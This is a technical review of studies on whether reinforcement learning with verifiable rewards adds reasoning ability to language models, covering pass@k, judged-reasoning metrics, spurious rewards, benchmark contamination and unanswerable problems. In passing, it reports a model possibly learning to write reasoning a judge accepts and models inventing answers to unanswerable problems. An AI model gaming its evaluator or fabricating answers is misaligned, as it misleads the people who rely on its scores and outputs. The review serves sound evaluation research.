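*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with the RL models trained from them. The base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both models in each pair had the same 16,384-token limit and the same prompt, which contained no worked examples. The team sampled 1,024 outputs per problem on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and usually 128 on larger benchmarks.

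The RL models scored higher at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL model trained from it solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, and tested it as training went on.

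| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1, % | Omni-MATH test, pass@256, % | MATH-500, pass@1, % | MATH-500, pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones and causes the model to lose some it had. According to their slides, the paper was a runner-up for the best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. Much later work responds to it.

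The loss on the Omni-MATH test problems looks real, at about 43 of 821 problems after 450 steps. But most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 had hardly changed. All six RL algorithms the team compared also gave a slightly higher pass@256 on MATH-500 than the base model. So even the team's own data don't support the claim that base models do better on every benchmark at large $k$.

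RL models' outputs are less varied, but that explains only part of their disadvantage at large $k$. When the team raised an RL model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, the base model still led at large $k$. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, however, beat its base model at every $k$, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher.

Saying that a solution is "already in" the base model is also problematic. A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, so any model would eventually solve every problem with unlimited sampling. Yue and colleagues accept this, but answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 outputs, which is few enough to draw in practice. Their claim is therefore about what a model can do with a limited number of outputs.

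### Lucky guesses

A program that guessed uniformly among AIME's 1,000 possible answers would be right at least once in 1,024 tries with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1024}\approx 0.64 .$$

With 1,024 tries per problem, a program that only guesses would "solve" about 19 of 30 problems, as many as the RL-trained 7B model did. The same program would score 0.1% on pass@1, so guessing adds almost nothing to that metric, but it can account for most of a pass@1,024 score.

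Real models don't guess uniformly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that two wrong answers from Qwen3 models to the same AIME problem agreed about 10 to 14% of the time, even with the models' thinking mode off. Uniform guesses would agree 0.1% of the time. A model that often repeats a few answers will produce the right one early if it is among them, and may never produce it otherwise. The 64% therefore doesn't estimate how much guessing raised any model's score. It does show that checking only final answers can't distinguish ability from luck with this many samples, and a base model that gives more varied answers gets more of them right by luck.

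Yue and colleagues checked for this risk by reading solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they checked the problems that each model answered correctly at least once but in fewer than 5% of its outputs. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the RL model for 23. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any working, which left 18. The base model had sound solutions to 5 of the 6 hardest problems it answered correctly, not counting an ambiguous seventh, and the RL model had sound solutions to 4 of its 6.

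These counts are small and depend on how strict the reader is. One of the two base-model solutions printed as correct concerns a town whose residents own various items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, and another output may well contain it without the errors, but a strict reader would reject this solution.

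### Counting only solutions with sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied with a metric called CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The metric uses the same formula as pass@k, but $c$ counts only outputs with a correct answer and reasoning that a judge model accepts.

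Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with the model that the DAPO team trained from it, sampling up to 1,024 outputs per problem on five mathematics benchmarks. They used an 8B model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each solution three times. They prompted it to look for missing steps and errors in calculation, logic and concepts, even when the final answer was right. They reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times.

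With ordinary pass@k, they saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. With CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every $k$ up to 1,024. Its lead was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model could already solve most problems with sound reasoning, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

Their examples support the reply. One AIME problem asks for the greatest number that is below $BD^2$ for every rhombus $ABCD$ whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make $BD^2$ equal to 960. It then misplaced a corner, which halved the result to 480. That is the right answer, so pass@k counts the problem as solved.

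Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for why rewards for answers should improve reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of outputs with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average weights that GRPO gives to the two kinds of output are

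$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \text{faulty: } -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

With $p=0.2$, $\alpha=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the average weights are about +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for faulty reasoning, so training favours sound reasoning even though nobody grades it. The average for faulty reasoning is negative because most of those outputs have wrong answers. A faulty solution with a right answer still gets the same positive weight as a sound one. Where a shortcut nearly always works, $\alpha-\beta$ is close to zero and training does little to favour sound reasoning.

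Their own training run shows this limit. After 400 steps, the model answered many training questions correctly almost every time, but for the median such question, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. When every output in a group earns the full reward, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, so it doesn't correct the remaining faults in the reasoning.

CoT-Pass@K also showed no clear advantage at large $k$ for a 7B model trained with RL from a distilled model. RLVR may therefore add less in mathematics when the starting model has already learned from a stronger one. In programming, however, where passing all the tests by luck is hard, two RL models kept a higher pass@k than the same distilled model.

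### How far the judge can be trusted

A larger $k$ gives the solver more chances to guess correctly and the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the base model gives 20 right answers to a problem, all with faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 10% of faulty solutions. The chance that it accepts at least one is 88%. Requiring three approvals for each solution would cut this to 2% if the verdicts were independent, but verdicts by one model on the same text are not, because a model that can't detect an error will probably miss it every time.

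Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge makes mistakes, and they checked many verdicts by hand. They concentrated on problems where pass@k was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@K was exactly zero. This is a good way to find sound solutions that the judge had wrongly rejected, but it can't find faulty ones that the judge had accepted. They also mention another possible explanation for their training results, that the model learned to write reasoning in which this judge finds no errors.

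*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the judging directly, using the original prompt and three judgments per solution. It inserted errors into the reasoning of solutions and, separately, changed their final answers. The reasoning errors hardly affected how often any judge accepted a solution. Acceptance depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. Wen and colleagues' judge also accepted most of the wrong answers.

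That result seriously weakens the case for the metric but doesn't completely refute the reply. In the same audit, CoT-Pass@K differed from pass@k on outputs from a Qwen2.5 base model, so the judge probably rejects some very poor reasoning, such as treating a rhombus as a square. The gap on AIME may be partly real, but these verdicts aren't enough to determine its size. On newer models, the metric adds almost nothing to pass@k. When the experimenters raised the token limit, pass@64 rose by more than 50 points, while the difference between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero throughout. Either nearly all of those right answers had sound reasoning or the judge accepted everything, and the metric can't distinguish between these explanations.

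*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compares individual steps rather than giving overall verdicts. For each problem, a reader compared a correct solution from the RL model with an incorrect one from the base model, without knowing which model wrote which, and named the step that made the difference. One set had 32 problems for which the base model produced eight outputs, none correct and at least one unfinished. The readers named 25 decisive steps. The base model had used 8 of them correctly but failed elsewhere, and had stated the other 17 without carrying them through.

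This supports Yue and colleagues' view of where the ideas come from. It doesn't settle whether RLVR adds ability, because a solution needs all its steps in the same output, and a model that starts to combine those steps can do something useful that it couldn't do before. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) still calls the question unresolved, and part of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability.

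### Following each problem through training

Researchers can also track the success rate on each problem. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on MATH with GRPO and sampled 64 outputs per problem before and after training. They give the most detailed results for the 1.5B model.

Nearly all of the model's improvement came on problems it could already solve some of the time. Among training problems, those it had solved in about 40% of outputs before training gained most, up to 45 points. On the test set, the gain peaked at about 35 points, for problems it had solved about 60% of the time. A majority vote over the model's outputs before training would have solved many of these problems. After training, the model could solve only two new problems in the training sample and none in the test set, a limit Qin and colleagues call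 a coverage wall.

Arithmetic partly explains why the gains are concentrated on problems with middling success rates. If training multiplied the odds of success by 6 on every problem, a 40% success rate would become 80%, while 95% would become 99% and 1% would become less than 6%. A plot of gains in percentage points therefore understates progress on very hard problems. The lack of newly solved test problems is better evidence about progress on these problems, although 64 outputs will usually include no correct answer if the success rate is 0.1%.

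They also used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether each solution contained the necessary steps and whether the model carried them out correctly. Even the 0.5B model usually had a workable plan for MATH-500 problems. GRPO had more effect on how well the models carried out their plans than on the plans themselves, which agrees with the comparison of decisive steps.

GRPO's formula explains why the hardest problems benefit least. If all 16 outputs for a problem are wrong, each reward equals the group's mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 contains a right answer only 1.6% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model, and the rare solution can disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses fall mainly on problems that the base model rarely solves.

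Pass@k can stay the same when gains and losses offset each other. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts the gains and losses separately on six mathematics benchmarks. It uses 4,096 or 8,192 outputs per problem for the first three models below and 256 for OLMo.

| RL model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
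| Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,406 | 2 | 34 | 105 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 1,407 | 8 | 12 | 120 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. For ProRL and Skywork, losses outnumber gains by far too much to be chance, but the 12-to-8 split could easily be chance and the 104-to-83 split is inconclusive. These counts are based on final answers, and even uniform random guessing would produce the right answer to almost every AIME problem at least once in 8,192 tries.

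Even with very large samples, one or two outputs can change how many problems count as solved. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), RL training on mathematics reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems that a Qwen model solved within 1,024 outputs from 27 to 25. The base model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once. A problem with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 goes unsolved in 37% of such runs, so this loss may be due to chance. On AIME 2025, the number of solved problems rose from 23 to 25. One of the two newly solved problems had only one right answer, but the other went from 0 to 24 right answers, which is a real improvement. The same training lowered a Gemma model's count on AIME 2025 from 20 to 18.

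A programming question in that study shows why someone should still read the outputs. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and a model trained on mathematics and code solved it in none, because every program it wrote timed out. From the count alone, a reader might conclude that the model had lost the ability to solve the problem.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also found real gains that the aggregate score hid. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 outputs became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolved, so pass@256 fell. Restricting the updates to problems with no success in eight outputs raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

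The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a partly pretrained model, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When the same model first went through supervised fine-tuning, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that RL raised a 1B model's pass@1 on GSM8K from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so that increase amounts to three more problems solved.

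### When wrong answers agree

RL can make a model's answers less varied without making its wording less varied. Wu and colleagues found RL models whose token predictions were less certain on average, but whose final answers were spread over fewer values. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitation and with DAPO's method. On Minerva, the RL version scored 40.8% with one attempt and the imitation version scored 36.0%, but with 256 attempts the imitation version scored 66.9% and the RL version 55.2%.

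In majority voting, the evaluator draws several outputs and keeps the most common answer, so the result depends partly on how varied the wrong answers are. If three of eight outputs are right, the vote succeeds when the five wrong answers all differ but fails when they are all the same. In the second case, the agreement also makes the wrong answer look reliable.

Althoubi measured this with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agree:

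$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)} ,$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong outputs and $n_a$ the number that give the wrong answer $a$. If four of six wrong outputs say 12 and two say 15, $C$ is $(12+2)/30$, or 47%.

The study drew eight outputs per problem from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their thinking mode on and off. Both modes use the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of writing out long reasoning and doesn't compare an RL model with its base model.

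| Chance that two wrong answers agree, % | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 37.9 | 50.9 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 29.7 | 48.7 |
| AIME, 8B | 14.1 | 26.3 |
| AIME, 32B | 9.6 | 19.3 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, which also covered AMC and two multiple-choice benchmarks. A model gets fewer problems wrong when it thinks, and the ones it still misses may be those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where each mode gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with thinking in all nine cases with enough problems to compare.

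Thinking did little harm to majority voting overall, because it also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the outputs were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On such problems, the vote picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, a difference that could be due to chance. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident outputs, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

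An evaluator who has stored the outputs can list the problems on which a model gives the same answer every time and that answer is marked wrong. In some cases the model will have made an error that voting cannot correct, and in others the answer key may be wrong.

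## Changing the problems or the reward

A model can give a right answer with sound reasoning and still lack the ability that its score suggests. It may have seen the problem before, or its skill may cover only problems very similar to its training data. Its score may also have risen for reasons unrelated to what the training rewarded. Someone reading the outputs will usually miss this, because nothing in them looks wrong. Evaluators therefore change the problems or the reward in a controlled way and compare the scores.

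### Completing a problem from its opening words

One MATH-500 problem asks how many whole numbers $n>1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. The answer is 7, because $n$ must divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, including the $2^{24}$, and solved it. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors.

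They repeated this test on six benchmarks and counted how often each model reproduced the rest of the problem exactly.

| Exact completions from the first 60% of the text, % | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

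The two Qwen models had almost certainly seen many of the problems in the top three rows. They completed none of the problems from the two newest benchmarks, so a general ability to guess how problems continue can't explain the results. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Tu and colleagues' similar test agrees with this result.

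The test works less well when the model is given more of the problem. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME 2025 problems exactly and Llama completed 10.0%, although neither could have been trained on them. AIME problems often end in stock phrases about $m+n$, which a model can predict even if the problem was not in its training data.

Exact completion shows that a model has memorized the question, but not necessarily the solution, since a capable model could complete the question from memory and then work out the answer. A benchmark may also be contaminated even if the model fails the test, because the training data may have included a paraphrase or a translation.

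### Rewards unrelated to the right answer

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several rewards, keeping everything else as similar as possible. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, points | Gain on AIME 2024, points |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| The most common of the untrained model's 64 answers | 27.1 | – |
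| A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Rewarding outputs by coin flip raised MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have been able to produce the additional correct answers. Even if most of the rewarded outputs happened to be correct, that would not explain the gain, because GRPO penalises unrewarded outputs, and most of those would have been correct too.

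The effect depended on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under all the non-random rewards. OLMo2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with rewards for right answers. Llama models improved little or not at all with random rewards or rewards for wrong answers, and sometimes got worse.

#### Formatting and prompts

One explanation is that the 49.4% starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template lowered the MATH-500 scores of two Qwen base models by 20 to 28 points. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it reached without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a separate post by Shao's team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised the model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Chandak and colleagues argue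 that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model's prompt includes a few worked examples, since these require no training.

#### Habits from pre-training

Another explanation is that RL reinforced a useful behavior, writing Python code. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 outputs contained code, although the model couldn't run it and instead predicted the program's output. Outputs with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for outputs without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of outputs with code to 95.6%.

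If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to 59.5%, accounting for about half of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues also tested the coding habit directly by making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15.0 points without training. The same sentence lowered the score of Qwen2.5-7B, which writes code often but badly, by 19.4 points. That model improved under RL mostly by switching from code to words.

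Shao and colleagues then gave each reward only if the output did not contain the word "python". The reward for boxed answers stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so rewarding boxes had also changed how the model solved problems, and a second extractor would not have removed the 13.8-point gain. The reward for wrong answers still produced its full gain on MATH-500 without Python, so the use of Python can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to right, so the reward went mostly to good reasoning.

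#### Leaked problems

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to memorised benchmark problems. To test this, they generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen, with up to 20 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. An exact match is rare when the answer is a number such as 6490.42220471333, so they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and a reference answer $b$, the reward was

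$$r=1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1)-\tfrac12\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right).$$

An answer of 6490.4 earns about 0.99, while 6500 earns about 0.50 because it is close only in relative terms.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and passed the best of 16 outputs from the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Inverting the reward caused performance to collapse.

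This shows that random rewards don't help with everything, but it is weaker evidence for memorisation than Wu and colleagues suggest. Unlike MATH-500, the new problems are long arithmetic, which leaves little choice of method, so a model might gain nothing by using its best method more often. AIME 2025 is a closer comparison because its problems resemble older ones. Rewards other than the one for right answers changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, compared with gains of about 10 points on AIME 2024. That fits the memorisation account, although the newer problems may also have been harder for the model.

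| Explanation | Main evidence | Result it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting and prompts | Changing only the prompt raises scores by about 20 points | The reward for boxes stops helping when code earns nothing |
| Habits from pre-training | Asking for Python raises the score by 15 points | The reward for wrong answers still works without Python |
| Leaked problems | Qwen completes old problems, and random rewards help much less on new ones | The same prompt about Python helps one Qwen model and harms another |

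These explanations are compatible, since a better prompt or a return to Python could also help a model recall a leaked solution. None of the tests fully separates the three explanations.

#### How random rewards can change a model

Random rewards can have a systematic effect because of clipping, the safeguard in GRPO that limits each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it. The reverse holds once it has fallen by more than that fraction. With random rewards, a probability that has moved too far in either direction therefore tends to move back.

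Wu and colleagues point out that the 20% limits work differently for very likely tokens. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85, it can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.02. Such a token can be pulled up after a fall but never down after a rise, so on average it becomes more likely. A token that starts at 0.5 can reach both limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so it has no such advantage. The model therefore does more of what it already does most often, whether that is writing Python or reciting a remembered solution.

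When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady gains and the rise in Python use disappeared, and individual runs rose or fell by chance. They made clipping their main explanation in a February 2026 revision of the paper.

Others dispute both the clipping explanation and the finding that random rewards improve accuracy. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything directly. In their account, it makes outputs more predictable, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards for Llama and QwQ models, and conclude that the leak of benchmark problems into Qwen's training data can't be the only cause. According to their review, another team found no consistent gain from random rewards and sometimes a loss. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards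 helped a Llama model on only two of the tasks tested.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the cause inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to solve would also fit that definition, so the experiment is partly circular.

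Whichever explanation is right, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 is weak evidence for a new training method tested on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because random rewards produce a gain as large. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or wrong rewards as a control and testing on several model families. Measured against random rewards, the gain from rewarding right answers is 7.7 points instead of 29.1.

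### New numbers in old problems

An evaluator can also keep a problem and change its numbers. In *Benchmarking LLMs’ Mathematical Reasoning with Unseen Random Variables Questions*, Hong, Wu and colleagues wrote 230 small programs that each pick new numbers, insert them into a problem and calculate the new answer. Half of the programs use problems from MATH, and half use mathematics questions adapted from problems on LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each program produced five versions of its problem.

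| Accuracy, % | MATH, original | MATH, new numbers | LeetCode, original | LeetCode, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.4 | 92.5 | 82.6 | 77.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 80.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.5 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 87.8 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.4 | 46.4 | 33.0 | 27.1 |

All 33 models did worse when the numbers in the problems were changed. On the MATH problems they lost between 4.5 and 15.1 points, and stronger models tended to lose less. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

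The LeetCode results don't fit well with recall, the obvious explanation. Hong and colleagues chose LeetCode because models were unlikely to have seen its problems as mathematics questions, yet the average loss was about 10 points on both halves. Models may have seen the original LeetCode examples during training on code. A simpler possibility is that the new versions are a little harder.

One of their examples shows how this could happen. The original problem has a right triangle with legs 10 and 24, so the hypotenuse is exactly 26 and the requested cosine is 5/13. Changing the legs to 16 and 10 makes the hypotenuse $\sqrt{356}$, and the program's expected answer is 0.85. The checker compares text strictly, so it would reject 0.848. Hong and colleagues controlled the size of the numbers by hand and found no significant increase in calculation errors, but the checker can reject an answer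 even when the calculation is correct.

They also report an Original Only Ratio, the share of problems for which a model solves the original but at most one of the five new versions. It was 12.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and 16.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems. If the ratio measured only memorisation, Llama's should have been lower. A weak model gets a high ratio partly by luck. If it solves every version with probability 0.5, independently, the expected ratio is

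$$0.5\times\left(0.5^5+5\times0.5^5\right)\approx 9.4\%,$$

although it has memorised nothing. Shao and colleagues even found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers, but stopped writing Python when they changed the story around the problem. Changing the numbers therefore tests one kind of familiarity and can miss another.

### Training on the test set

Benchmarks usually come with a training set and a test set, on the assumption that success on unseen problems shows a general skill. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this by deliberately training one model on the test set. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) compares it with a model trained on the training set:

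$$\text{OPG}=\frac{A_{\text{test-trained}}-A_{\text{train-trained}}}{A_{\text{test-trained}}},$$

where both accuracies $A$ are for the test set.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before RL, % | RL on training set, % | RL on test set, % | OPG, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepScaler, mixed competition problems | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1 |
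| HeadQA, medical exam questions | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7 |

The two models did about equally well on every benchmark. Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen test problems no longer measure how well RL generalises.

A small gap shows that, with this training recipe, access to the test problems gave hardly any advantage. This is informative on HeadQA because both models improved by about 23 points. But a small gap can also mean that the training worked as intended and what the model learned from one set of exam questions carried over to another. In that case, the benchmark may be correctly measuring generalisation, though only to similar questions.

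A small gap doesn't rule out memorisation or a contaminated test set. The base model may have seen the test problems before either kind of RL, which is a real concern for Qwen models and MATH. Chen and colleagues answer that RL clearly improved the base models, but a model that has seen the problems can still improve, as the random rewards showed. On MATH, their 3B model gained only 2.0 points from RL on the training set and 2.2 from RL on the test set, so there was almost no effect to compare.

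The "oracle" is also a poor upper limit. After five passes over the MATH test problems, with a reward for every right answer, the 7B model still got a quarter of them wrong. RL with one reward per output may be a slow way to memorise answers. Supervised fine-tuning gave much larger gaps, up to 36%, but it also made the models worse. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the MATH test set lowered its accuracy on that same set from 68.8% to 64.2%.

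Dividing by total accuracy also makes the gap look small. On GSM8K, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 87.5% when it was trained on the training set, and to 88.9% when it was trained on the test set. The OPG is only 1.5%, but training on the training set achieved 77% of the gain from training on the test set. Reporting that share as well would show how much the test problems helped.

### Narrow gains that an average hides

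Chen and colleagues also trained a separate 7B model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. The models' average scores over all levels were nearly equal, from 78.6% to 80.1%. On the hardest level, though, the model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the model trained on the easiest level scored 52.0%, no better than before training. Each model was tested on the training problems of every level, so the model trained on the hardest level had already practised on those problems. On the next-hardest level, it scored 73.0%, a point below the untrained model. This looks like the advantage from seen problems that the OPG had not detected.

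In another test, a model trained on 2,000 similar problems gained 17.5 points on new problems of the same kind, gained nothing on moderately different ones, and lost 2.5 points on the most different ones. The gain clearly did not extend to other kinds of problems, but the loss amounts to two problems out of 80, so it does not prove that narrow training does harm.

Alam and Rastogi found something similar in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), which tested two combinatorial problems, scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence. RLVR improved the scores, but often by reinforcing superficial rules of thumb instead of teaching the model new strategies.

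Chen and colleagues also changed the rules of mathematics in some problems. For example, a problem might tell the model to add before it multiplies, so that $2+3\times4$ equals 20 instead of 14. The RL-trained 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In the example they describe, it ignored the new rule and used the usual order. They did not report how the untrained models did on these problems, so RL may not have caused the drop.

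### Problems that have no answer

Ordinary benchmarks contain only problems that have answers, so a model never loses points by guessing. The same is usually true in training. A guess with a 2% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.02, while "I don't know" earns 0, so training favours guessing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how RL affects a model's willingness to decline to answer. They built a set of mathematics problems with missing or ambiguous information, where the right response is to say that the problem has no answer. Standard RL reduced refusal rates by more than 80% in some cases. If that figure is relative, it could mean a fall from 50% to below 10% or from 5% to below 1%, which would affect users very differently.

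Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the lost tendency to refuse, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 1% to 73% on the team's own problems and from 1% to 81% on another set, according to a second-hand summary, Learnopoly's *Teaching AI to say “I don’t know”*.

Training on unanswerable problems might teach a model to give up on hard problems that do have answers. Suppose a model can't tell which problems lack information, and its chance of solving an answerable one is $p$. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, always declining earns an average reward of 0.1 and always guessing earns $0.9p$, so declining earns more whenever $p$ is below 11%. Shi and colleagues report that their models instead learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, and that this carried over to factual questions.

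Refusal rates on unanswerable problems should be reported with the share of answerable problems that the model declines, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. *TreeCut* (Ouyang) provides pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems for measuring both. It represents a word problem as a tree of quantities, removes one that the answer depends on, and keeps the complete version for comparison. In the worst settings, GPT-4o gave made-up answers to 64% of the unanswerable problems and o3-mini to 44%. Both models are old, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of RL.

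*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) accepts the diagnosis and proposes a new training method that rewards a model for declining to answer and also for identifying what is missing. This is stricter than rewarding refusal alone, which a model could learn as a stock phrase. The paper does not repeat the 2025 measurement.

### Reading the outputs to altered problems

Reading outputs is much more informative once the problems have changed. A correct solution to the complete $2^{24}$ problem could come from either memory or reasoning. If the model solves the problem from only its opening words, that one output is enough to show that the model memorized it, because nobody could deduce the missing number. The completion rate measures how common this is across the benchmark.

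The same applies to missing information. Suppose a problem says that Maria buys some pens at $3 each and a notebook for $5, and asks for the total. If an output begins "Since Maria buys 4 pens" and ends with $17, its arithmetic is correct but the number of pens is invented. A reader who knows that the problem never gave this number will spot the error at once, and a program that removes quantities from problems can help by recording which one it removed.

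Shao and colleagues discovered the model's habit of writing Python by reading its outputs. In one, the model worked out the distance between two points, wrote a short program and reported the program's result as 10.816653826391969, although the program never ran. Both the digits and the final answer, $3\sqrt{13}$, were correct. The researchers could then track the habit through training just by counting the outputs that contained the word "python".

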